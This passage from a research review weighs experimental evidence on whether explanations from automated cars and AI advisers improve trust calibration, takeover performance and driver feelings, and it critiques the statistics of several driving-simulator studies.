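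On both this account and the practical case, a reason should make the driver more comfortable with a good suggestion. The predictions differ when the car is wrong. If the driver checks the reason against the road, a bad suggestion should become easier to reject, and trust should fall on that occasion. If the reason only reduces uncertainty, the driver should feel as reassured as with a good suggestion and accept the bad one. An experiment in which the car is always right can't distinguish between these two processes, however much trust increases. The same driver might also do both, checking the reason when there is time and settling for reassurance when there isn't.

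### Evidence from operators of unmanned vehicles

Some of the closest tests outside driving come from military research on "agent transparency", the extent to which an automated assistant shows its plans, reasoning and expectations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, the assistant recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

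In three of the eight missions at each level, the assistant's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. The experiment therefore included enough bad suggestions to test the practical case. A participant who always followed the assistant would have been wrong in nine of the twenty-four missions.

Participants performed better as transparency increased. Their workload did not rise on subjective or objective measures, and they did not respond more slowly. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research in which greater transparency improved performance and trust calibration but also increased workload and response time.

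The improvement in performance is good evidence for the practical case, because participants could not have achieved it by indiscriminately accepting more of the first-choice plans. The experiment also found an increase in trust, which is harder to interpret. The assistant was wrong equally often at every level of transparency, so participants came to trust it more although it was no more reliable. That fits uncertainty reduction theory at least as well as it fits the idea that people were checking. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether trust fell in the missions where the assistant was wrong, which an overall trust score doesn't show.

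*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) reports tests of interfaces for managing several kinds of robotic vehicle. As transparency increased, people trusted the assistant more appropriately, and the combined performance of human and machine improved.

Chen and Barnes's interfaces followed a model that adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the assistant. At the first level, the assistant shows its goals and proposed actions. At the second it adds its reasoning, and at the third its predictions and how uncertain they are. When an experiment adds these levels cumulatively, an improvement at the third level could come from the predictions rather than the reasons. Comparing the first two levels isolates the reasons better, though the second-level display still contains more information overall.

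These operators also differ from a driver in two large ways. Their main task was to choose between plans, so they were already attending to the decision when the assistant's recommendation appeared, whereas the driver first has to stop working on a puzzle and find the right vehicle. Operators in the 2016 experiment also faced bad recommendations in more than a third of their missions, which gave them good reason to keep checking. A driver might go for months without a bad suggestion, and Bainbridge expected that people would no longer monitor a machine effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

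## The view that explanations are often unnecessary or harmful

Sceptics accept that a reason can help a driver who checks it against the road, but they doubt that many drivers will check. If people take any reason as a sign that the car is competent, explanations will lead them to follow bad suggestions as well as good ones. Explanations also take time to hear, and a car that drives well might earn trust without them. Most of the evidence for this view comes from people taking a computer's advice at a desk, so it applies to some driving situations better than others.

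### Reasons that persuade people to accept bad advice

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation made students trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

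Later studies often found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone did better than the person alone and better than the two together. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons.

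Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was either a set of highlighted influential words or phrases in the review or a short written argument for the logic question.

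On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and adding highlights for the recommended answer made no significant difference (88%). But the average concealed opposite effects, because for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided.

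Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested advice that people could check at a glance. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates, an omission participants could have noticed by comparing the list with the picture.

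When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. The second group followed the bad suggestion in 64% of cases, so they rejected only about a third of the bad suggestions. The careful driver in the previous section's example rejected 80%.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried three designs intended to make people think first. Participants had to request the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait thirty seconds for it. These designs raised the success rate when the AI was wrong to 27%, still far below the rate without AI. Participants seldom used the AI's explanations, even though they could have checked them. Every version with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a suggestion alone would have misled people less.

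Companies may also have an interest in persuasive explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) points out that a symptom-checking app's explanations are meant to get people to follow its instructions on where to seek care, whereas users want to know what is causing their symptoms. A carmaker that wants drivers to keep using its automation could similarly be tempted to use explanations to persuade them.

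In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers emphasize explanations less. But the averages cover very different tasks, and there were too few studies to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others.

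Their later analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations in the 171 results that allowed the comparison. But this time, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. This finding is exploratory because the analysis tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. It also has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified, since people can improve by agreeing more often with an AI that is better than they are.

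The best reply to this argument is that many of these explanations gave people little new information to check. Someone judging a review can already read all of it, so highlighting words shows them only what influenced the AI. But a driver who is told "A van has stopped ahead" may learn something new about the road and can confirm it by looking. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, operators of unmanned vehicles made better decisions when they received information about the assistant's reasoning, although its recommendation was often wrong.

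*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that users became worse at detecting a large language model's wrong answers as its explanations became more convincing. But one explanation format had a high helpfulness rating (72.4%) and, among the responses that rated it helpful, the highest accuracy and least false trust, so a useful explanation need not mislead. The meal study remains a problem for this reply, because most participants didn't use the evidence even though it was in the picture in front of them.

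### Reasons with no content

A more radical objection is that the content of a reason may hardly matter. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz reported three field experiments on whether people pay attention to the meaning of a request. In the best-known one, an experimenter asked to go first at a copying machine, sometimes adding that they had to make copies. Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so this gave no reason to let the experimenter go first. It still worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small.

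Researchers call such a message a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill. An example in a car would be "The car is slowing down because it needs to reduce its speed." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with placebic explanations of computer decisions. In one, both real and empty explanations made people trust a recommendation system more. In another, empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. However, one experiment found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human rather than a machine.

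People are also poor judges of which explanations reveal how a system works. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, users rated the model's own reasoning traces the least helpful for understanding how it reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated afterwards, independently of the model's process.

More detail can reduce trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kizilcec on an algorithm that graded students' work. Explaining the grading procedure tended to increase trust, but giving details of the specific calculation reduced it. A designer who cared only about trust would therefore have a reason to omit the details.

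People may listen more carefully when more is at stake. According to the same 2021 paper, raising the stakes in Langer and colleagues' work eliminated the effect of empty reasons but not of informative ones. A lane change at 50 km/h matters more than a place at a copying machine, so drivers might notice that a message is empty. They might also be too rushed to think about it, and we can't tell from the copying-machine study which is more likely.

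Defenders of explanations can also point to outcomes other than agreement and trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* followed an earlier study by the same researchers in which crowdworkers learned to solve chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. Those who received explanations they could act on did significantly better in tests than those who received placebic ones, so the content of the explanations mattered when people had to use it.

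This makes placebo effects mainly a problem for studies that rely on questionnaires. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends including a condition without explanations when their effect is uncertain. A study of trust in a car also needs a condition with an equally long message that explains nothing. Otherwise, if drivers trust the car more after "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" than after silence, a researcher can't tell how much of the increase came from the explanation's content.

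### The attention that listening takes

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres during a three-second message and about 140 metres during a fuller, ten-second explanation. A driver with fifteen seconds to take the wheel would have only five left after the longer explanation, and might have made better use of some of those ten seconds by looking in the mirrors.

The evidence that the effort of listening to explanations harms drivers is mostly indirect. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human gave conflicting advice. Trust in the automated tool fell as workload increased. An explanation that added to a driver's workload might therefore reduce the trust it was meant to build. But the participants weren't driving, and the result concerns workload in general rather than the effort of listening to an explanation.

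Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, let drivers in a simulator watch YouTube videos while the car drove itself. The drivers had to pause the video by hand before or after they reacted to a problem. The researchers observed that this complicated the drivers' response, but they didn't measure the effect. They suggest pausing the video automatically, which would help direct attention to the road without giving the driver anything more to listen to.

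A short reason may demand hardly any more attention than an instruction. "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" takes no longer to hear than "Please watch the road carefully and prepare to drive." Drivers can also look up while they listen, and a reason that directs them to the right car may save them time searching for it. The objection is therefore strongest against long messages and messages that begin when the driver should already be acting.

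### Trust earned by driving well

Passengers rarely ask an experienced driver to justify each use of the brakes, because they have seen that the driver brakes sensibly. Sceptics of explanations think automated cars can earn trust in the same way. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites some studies in which people said they wanted explanations from AI systems, and others in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked.

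*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people may need trust because explanation is difficult, and so questions the usual order in which explanation comes before trust. The driver with the tablet can't review a car's calculations in fifteen seconds, and has to depend partly on how well the car has driven before.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which people used classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations did not increase self-reported trust in any of them. They reduced trust in the best classifier and had no effect on trust in the worst. For the middle one, random explanations reduced trust, while explanations that reflected its workings made no significant difference. Explanations did not persuade people to trust the worst classifier, which fits the argument from reliability but counts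 against the sceptics' claim that people will accept anything if given a reason.

Ebinger and colleagues tested how drivers' trust changes with the behaviour of an automated car. Forty drivers each made three trips of about fifteen minutes on a simulated motorway with level 3 automation. The first trip was in sunshine, and the automation worked reliably. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on their performance.

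| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The drivers had received no information about the system's limitations. They saw the rain, felt less confident and watched the road more. The low-risk drive always came first, but Ebinger and colleagues note that trust usually grows with use, which should have worked against this result.

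On the third trip, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane, for about twenty seconds each time. Trust fell by roughly a third, whether the failures came early or late in the trip. Among the twenty drivers who had early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second one ended, and it eventually recovered fully, although nobody had explained the failures to them.

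The experiment shows that drivers can regain trust without an explanation. Since no group received one, it can't show whether an explanation would have helped. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students continued to distrust reliable aids when they didn't know why the aids made mistakes, which suggests that it might have. The full recovery of trust may also have been unwarranted. The drivers had seen the car leave its lane twice and never learned why, so they couldn't know whether the cause had gone away. With a reason such as "The camera has lost the lane markings", they would have known when to be careful again.

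A good driving record is also of limited use at a handover. A driver may completely trust a car that always announces when it won't drive through roadworks, but still not know where the cones are or what nearby cars have been doing.

### How closely explainability and trust are related

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, tried to measure how strongly explainability is related to trust across many kinds of AI. They searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both terms. They kept 90 studies from 1,305 records, excluding those that used incorrect statistical methods or did not report the main statistics, such as sample sizes and correlation coefficients.

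Atf and Lewis report a pooled correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 in their table and 0.194 in their text, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability statistically account for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by their own scale.

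The correlation can't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may also find it easier to understand. About 78% of the variation among the results reflected differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average may not describe any particular kind of system well. Of the 90 studies, 30 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, whose results are hard to convert into a correlation coefficient.

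Sceptics can cite the result as evidence that explanations do little for trust, but the correlation could be weak even if explanations worked perfectly, because a good explanation should increase trust in a good system and reduce it in a bad one. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may create distrust and simply let users work out whether trust is justified.

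### From advice on a screen to control of a car

In the advice studies, Bansal and colleagues' participants took around 17 seconds to judge a review and around a minute to answer a logic question, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants took roughly half a minute per meal. A driver with fifteen seconds has almost as long as someone judging a beer review, but the review doesn't change while the person reads it, and nothing bad happens if the answer is late. The driver starts out doing a puzzle on a tablet, and the gap in the next lane may close before the driver has found it.

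Over-reliance probably also occurs with suggested lane changes. It may be worse there, because accepting the suggestion is the quickest response when there is little time to check. An unchanged average would also be less reassuring than for beer reviews, because a collision does far more harm than a delay.

These findings apply poorly to handovers, where the driver has no suggestion to reject. The remaining danger is that the driver looks only at the hazard mentioned in the message and misses another.

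Most of the remedies that Buçinca and colleagues tested are too slow for a car. A thirty-second wait is twice as long as the driver has, and asking the driver to decide before seeing the suggestion would work only for a manoeuvre that could be delayed.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found in their 2024 analysis that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A driver who has just looked up from a tablet is briefly worse at driving than the car. If the pattern applies to driving, the car should avoid asking such a driver to approve a manoeuvre that it can perform safely alone, but it still has to ask for help when it reaches the limits of what it can do.

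### What sceptics should expect from driving experiments

Taken together, the four arguments lead to predictions that researchers can test in a simulator:

- If two groups of drivers get an equally early warning, the group that also hears the reason will take over no faster and drive no better afterwards.
- An empty reason will raise trust ratings about as much as a real one.
- Drivers who hear a plausible reason for a bad suggestion will accept it more often than drivers who hear only the suggestion.
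- With only a few seconds available, longer messages will increase workload and delay the response.
- Changes in how reliably the car drives will affect trust more than changes in what it tells the driver.

Sceptics could be right about explanations in only some situations. An explanation might help a driver find the hazard during a handover, for example, but do harm when the car proposes a lane change that the driver should refuse.

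## What to explain: the action, the reason or both

A message explaining automatic braking can describe the action, give the reason or do both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014, usually cited as 2015) compared these options in a driving simulator. Drivers preferred the reason alone but steered best when they heard both. Researchers still cite these findings, although the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

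### A car that brakes for obstacles

Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27, half of them women, took part at Stanford University for course credit. They sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three large screens and drove 12 km through city streets, suburbs and highway. They steered, accelerated and did the ordinary braking themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. The students were in four groups, which differed in what a voice announced about one second before the car braked automatically.

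| | With the reason | Without the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **With the action** | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | "Car is braking" |
| **Without the action** | "Obstacle ahead" | No message |

This two-by-two design lets researchers estimate the effect of each message and test whether one changes the effect of the other (an interaction).

Unlike the driver with the tablet, these students had to watch the road and steer throughout. The experiment therefore tests messages about a brief intervention, and its results may not carry over to handovers.

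After the drive, the students rated how well certain adjectives described their feelings (anxious, annoyed, frustrated) and the car (intelligent, helpful, dominant, reliable). The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car went over the edge of the road.

Drivers who heard a reason, with or without a message about the action, accepted the car more than those who heard no reason (24.32 against 21.35). Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both messages. Of the six driving measures, only road-edge excursions differed significantly, averaging 2.81 for drivers who heard only "Car is braking" and 1.06 for those who heard both messages.

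Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", drove no better than those who heard nothing. The abstract's statement that reason messages led to "better driving performance" is therefore true only in comparison with the action message alone.

### Problems with the figures

Koo and colleagues describe both rating scales as averages of answers from 1 to 10, but such an average can't reach 24, so the figures make sense only as sums. Acceptance was rated on four adjectives, so the difference is then about three-quarters of a point per adjective (6.1 against 5.3).

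The scale for feelings has a more serious problem. According to the paper, the researchers reversed it so that higher scores meant more positive feelings. But the group they describe as feeling worst has a mean of 15.57, and the one they describe as feeling best has 11.75. Most likely they never reversed the scores, and higher scores mean more anxiety, annoyance and frustration. In their discussion, they consistently describe the combined message as unpopular. If they did reverse the scale, drivers liked the combined message best, and the paper's trade-off between comfort and safety disappears.

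Some of the paper's significance levels are also wrong. It reports the interaction for feelings as F(1,60) = 5.90 with *p* below 0.001, where *p* is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. That F value corresponds to a *p* of about 0.02. For road-edge excursions, the paper reports F(1,60) = 6.92 with *p* below 0.01, but that F value corresponds to about 0.011.

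The second error matters more than its size suggests, because the researchers tested six driving measures. Even if the messages had no effect and the measures were unrelated, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The result for excursions narrowly misses that threshold. Still, the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is more than one standard deviation, so the study is worth repeating with more drivers.

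The paper's subtitle includes "driver understanding", but none of the listed measures tests it. Nobody asked the drivers why the car had braked or what else it would brake for. The paper uses the acceptance score as its measure of trust, but only one of the score's four adjectives, "reliable", comes close to Lee and See's definition. A driver could call a car "dominant", another of the four, without trusting it.

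### Overload and responsibility

Koo and colleagues offer two main mechanisms. The first is overload, which they think made drivers anxious. A driver who hears "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" has to think about the car and the road at once, with very little time to decide which to deal with first. The timing may have made this worse, because the message takes more than two seconds to say and the braking probably began before it ended.

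The second mechanism is a shift in drivers' locus of control, their sense of whether they or something outside them determines what happens. Drivers who hear "Car is braking" may conclude that the car is responsible for dealing with the situation and become passive. They then neglect the steering as well, although the car controls only the brakes.

Neither mechanism easily explains both results. Overload could explain the bad feelings, but overloaded drivers should also steer badly, and those who heard both messages stayed on the road best. The shift in responsibility could explain the poor steering after "Car is braking", but the combined message contains the same words. The added reason would have to cancel their effect, perhaps by turning the driver's attention back to the road.

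Koo and colleagues also suggest that drivers who heard only the action wondered why the car was braking. This would hurt their steering without changing who they thought was responsible. Alternatively, the message may have annoyed them by announcing what they were about to notice anyway.

A further experiment could separate these accounts by changing the messages:

- **"Car is braking. Keep steering."** This tells drivers that they are still responsible but gives no reason. If it prevents excursions as well as the combined message does, the problem was responsibility. If only the reason prevents them, drivers needed to know about the obstacle.
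- **The combined message, several seconds earlier.** If drivers then feel as comfortable as those who hear only the reason, the short time available probably caused the overload.
- **An equally long message with no reason.** If drivers dislike it as much as the combined message, its length is to blame.

Researchers would also need to measure workload, ask drivers who they thought was in control, and check whether the excursions happened just after a message or elsewhere on the course. The 2014 paper reports none of these.

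The action message did poorly when it described automatic braking, which is hard to miss, and the simulator added a braking sound. In Norman's example, the autopilot was making corrections that the crew had failed to notice, so the poor result may not count against his case for regular reports from the machine. An action message may be more useful for something the driver can't perceive, such as a car that is increasingly correcting for a crosswind.

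In their next paper, *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations*, Koo, Shin and colleagues (2016) found that voice alerts before automatic braking strongly affected drivers' experience and responses. This supports designing such alerts carefully, but it doesn't settle whether they should state the action or the reason.

Responsibility is a more pressing issue when the car takes control from someone who is driving. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied these interventions and concluded that they need clear communication. Here "The car is steering" may be the most important part of the message, because a driver who doesn't know this could steer against the car.

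### A written reason before an urgent takeover

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested reasons on people whose situation was much closer to that of the driver with the tablet. Their 54 participants, mostly students at Shenzhen University, worked on a number puzzle while a simulated car drove itself through fog, rain and roadworks. A light changed from green to yellow to red as the car's confidence that it could handle the conditions fell. When the light was red, half the participants also saw a short text such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low".

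In the fog, the car detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead and signalled the driver to take over, leaving three seconds to respond. Participants who had seen the reason responded faster and kept a longer minimum time to collision, which is the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction. Some of them took over before the request came.

Both groups saw the red light, so this comes close to comparing the same early warning with and without a reason. The text may still have worked as an extra warning, regardless of its content. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how much the two groups looked at the road.

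Huang and colleagues also found that people who received the reason varied more in their position within the lane. They interpret this as less stable driving, possibly because knowing about the danger added to the drivers' mental load. But the drivers had to get around a stopped vehicle, and steering around it earlier or giving it more room would also increase this variation.

The participants who saw reasons accepted the car less and found it less useful, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or reported workload. Huang and colleagues suspect that the text seemed redundant because the lights already signalled the danger. The workload result gives little support to the idea that a reason overloads drivers, though a few words of text may demand less than a spoken sentence during emergency braking.

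These statistics also warrant caution because the researchers probably counted repeated measurements from the same person as if they came from different people, which can make chance differences look significant. With 54 people in six groups, a test that counts each person once has at most 48 degrees of freedom for estimating chance variation, but the published tests have between 65 and 96. The finding on lane position (*p* = 0.047) is the least reliable, and those on takeover time and time to collision (both 0.007) are somewhat more reliable.

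### Reasons and reassurance for people who are only watching

In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, an online experiment by Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), adding a reason to an action message made people feel better, whereas it had made Koo and colleagues' drivers feel worse. The 270 online participants watched 15- to 25-second videos in which an automated car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or made an emergency stop. Each participant saw one of these situations three times, each time with a different message in both speech and text.

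The "no explanation" condition still included a message describing the car's status or decision, which this report calls an action message. The "rational" explanation added the reason, and the "affective" explanation added both the reason and soothing words.

Compared with stating the action alone, giving the reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and improved feelings by 0.19. Adding reassurance increased these differences to 0.34 and 0.37, though its extra effect was significant only for feelings. The style of message also affected trust, but it did not significantly affect satisfaction with the explanation or whether people intended to use such a car.

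Jin and colleagues analysed the 810 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave three. This probably makes the test comparing messages too strict, because it ignores the fact that the same people rated the different messages. It also makes the test comparing driving situations too lenient, because those ratings came from different groups of people. The finding that people were more satisfied with explanations of emergency stops than of ordinary following is therefore less certain than it looks.

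Participants who watched a video could give the whole message their attention because they weren't steering and couldn't crash. This may explain why they liked a combination that Stanford's drivers disliked, and it makes the result more relevant to level 4 passengers than to drivers. The soothing words added no information about the road, so their benefit, like that of empty reasons, doesn't show that people learned anything from them.

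### How much detail people want

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, first asked eleven workshop participants to design a display for an automated car. Some wanted little more than a navigation screen, with explicit messages only in an emergency. Others wanted to see at any moment how the car interpreted the scene and chose its actions, which they considered crucial for trusting it.

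The researchers then tested both designs online with 206 licensed drivers, who looked at still images and read a narrative of the drive. The simple display contained a map and the car's speed. The detailed one listed the data the car was processing, such as nearby objects and current traffic rules, and the car's recommended action.

In one scenario, the car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school comes into view from behind some trees. People with the simple display lost some trust and comfort when the car slowed, and regained them once they could see the school. The ratings of people with the detailed display stayed steady. A reason should be most useful in situations like this, where the driver can't see the cause.

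The differences were modest. At the moment of slowing, the effect size was 0.21 for trust and 0.28 for comfort. The figure for trust means that if each person who saw the detailed display is paired with each person who saw the simple one, the person with the detailed display gave the higher rating in 21 percentage points more of the pairs than the person with the simple display did. In the other scenario, where a car cuts in dangerously on a highway, the detailed display again raised trust slightly.

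Tanevska and colleagues also asked participants what they would do at each point, with options ranging from checking their phone to taking the wheel. These choices depended much more on the road situation than on the display, which made almost no difference except when the car slowed near the school. People can therefore feel better about an informative display and still watch the road about as closely as before, which is desirable if they have to supervise the car.

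Other studies differ on whether more detail helps. In *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, people watched two videos of each of three driving scenes. They generally had a better experience and more confidence in the system when the explanation was more detailed. But Tanevska and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers rated the system as trustworthy and safe regardless of how much feedback it gave.

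They also summarise a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues that compared no explanation, a simple explanation and an "attributional" one, which gives causes. When the situation seemed risky, people trusted the car most without an explanation and least with the attributional one, and the order reversed when the situation seemed safe. Jin and colleagues did not find that the effect of explanations depended on the driving situation, but all their videos may have felt safe to people sitting at a computer.

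In these studies, a more detailed message can name more objects, describe more of the car's reasoning, or add a prediction, as in Zhou's (2022) proposal to build explanations on the levels of situation awareness. The detailed display near the school combined raw data, reasons and a recommended action, so we can't tell from its advantage which of these people valued. More specific messages can also reveal the car's mistakes, which may justifiably lower trust.

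Several papers from 2025 study the content of explanations from the user's side. *Balancing transparency and control* (Peintner, Manger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the level of detail affects people's perception of automated vehicles. *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) asks which types of content build trust, and separates trust based on judgement from trust based on feeling. That distinction would be useful for studying reassuring messages, which might make people feel more trust without giving them any grounds to judge that the vehicle deserves it. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) investigates how people would improve the explanations they are shown. Such preferences can help designers avoid irritating messages, but the people in Tanevska and colleagues' workshop disagreed about what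 they wanted, and Koo and colleagues' drivers apparently disliked the message they steered best with.

### Which content suits which goal

The studies that reported enough detail to compare differ in what they added a reason to:

| Comparison | How people felt about the car or drive | How they drove |
|---|---|---|
| Reason against silence (Koo and colleagues, 2014) | Higher acceptance | No difference |
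| Action and reason against action alone (Koo and colleagues, 2014) | Higher acceptance, but worse feelings | Fewer road-edge excursions |
| Action and reason against action alone (Jin and colleagues) | Lower perceived risk, better feelings | Not tested |
| Warning light and written reason against light alone (Huang and colleagues) | Lower acceptance and usefulness | Faster takeover, more variation in lane position |

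If the aim is an explanation people will like, a short reason is the best choice for someone who is driving and has a second or two to listen. Passengers with more time may prefer the action and the reason together, with some reassurance. Neither preference is universal, since participants in Huang and colleagues' study preferred the car that gave no written reason.

For safe driving, the clearest advice is to avoid announcing an obvious action without its reason. In the Stanford study, giving both the action and the reason had the best result on only one of six measures, and there is no good evidence that giving a reason during emergency braking improves driving compared with silence. The case for giving a reason is stronger before a takeover, because drivers who were given one in Huang and colleagues' experiment responded sooner and stayed further from a collision. However, this evidence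 comes from a single small experiment whose analysis needs correcting.

These experiments measured feelings, ratings and driving, so they don't show which message drivers understand best. In principle a driver needs both parts, because "Car is braking" leaves out the cause and "Obstacle ahead" leaves out what the car will do. The Stanford drivers could infer the car's response from "Obstacle ahead" because the researchers had told them beforehand that the alerts signalled the car's own action, and braking was the only thing it could do. In a car that might also change lanes or hand over control, a driver who hears only "Obstacle ahead" can't know whether to wait or take the wheel.

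## When to explain: before, during or after the event

In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers heard each message about one second before the car braked. A car that plans further ahead can explain a manoeuvre much earlier, and any car can explain one afterwards. The best time to explain depends on what the person has to do next. A level 4 passenger can listen at leisure, but a message may use up some of the time that a level 3 driver has for taking the wheel.

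### Before or after a manoeuvre

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, compared explanations before and after a manoeuvre in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. Their 32 participants, 27 years old on average, sat in a stationary car surrounded by projection screens. The simulated automation was at level 4, and the researchers told participants they couldn't take control. Each person made four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive the car did three unexpected but sensible things, such as changing lanes to avoid a stopped police car. The drives differed in what the car told the participants:

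- **No explanation.** The car acted without comment.
- **Before.** Seven seconds before acting, the car gave a message such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- **After.** Within one second of acting, it gave a message such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- **Permission.** The car explained what it proposed to do, and seven seconds later asked the participant to approve or refuse aloud.

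Every message combined an action with a reason, so the experiment is about when to give the two together.

After each drive, participants rated the car's competence, predictability, reliability and similar qualities from 1 to 7. They trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it gave no explanation (*p* = 0.013) or explained them afterwards (*p* = 0.018). But when Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for explanations given before and after, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (*p* = 0.482). Similarly, in a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, reasons given after a takeover did not significantly raise trust.

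The timing of the explanations made no significant difference to anxiety or workload. But average workload over all the drives was only 3.5 on a scale up to 20, and average anxiety was 2.6 out of 7. People this relaxed can't become much calmer, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations reassure worried passengers.

Du and colleagues based their predictions on uncertainty reduction theory. They expected any explanation to help, because people learn why the car acted, and an early one to help more, because people also learn what will happen next. Only the second prediction held for trust. A late explanation comes after the lane change has already startled the passenger, and learning the cause doesn't undo the surprise.

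Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concluded that explanations promote trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions". In the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, he compared the car to a friend who is running late and who keeps more of your trust by calling ahead than by arriving with an excuse.

His analogy applies equally well to a warning that gives no reason. If a friend calls to say "I'll be half an hour late", you can change your plans without knowing why. None of the four drives included an early message without a reason, such as "Slowing down in seven seconds", so participants may have valued the notice and cared little about being told of the oversized vehicle.

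### Different events on each drive

The comparison between the drives has a more basic problem, because the car met different events on each one.

| Drive | Other vehicles | Police | Change of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Swerving vehicle ahead | Stopped on the shoulder | Road construction |
| Before | Oversized vehicle blocking the road | Approaching from behind | Heavy traffic |
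| After | Truck stopped abruptly ahead | Stopped on the shoulder | Road hazard |
| Permission | Vehicle with flashing hazard lights | Approaching from behind | Unclear lane markings |

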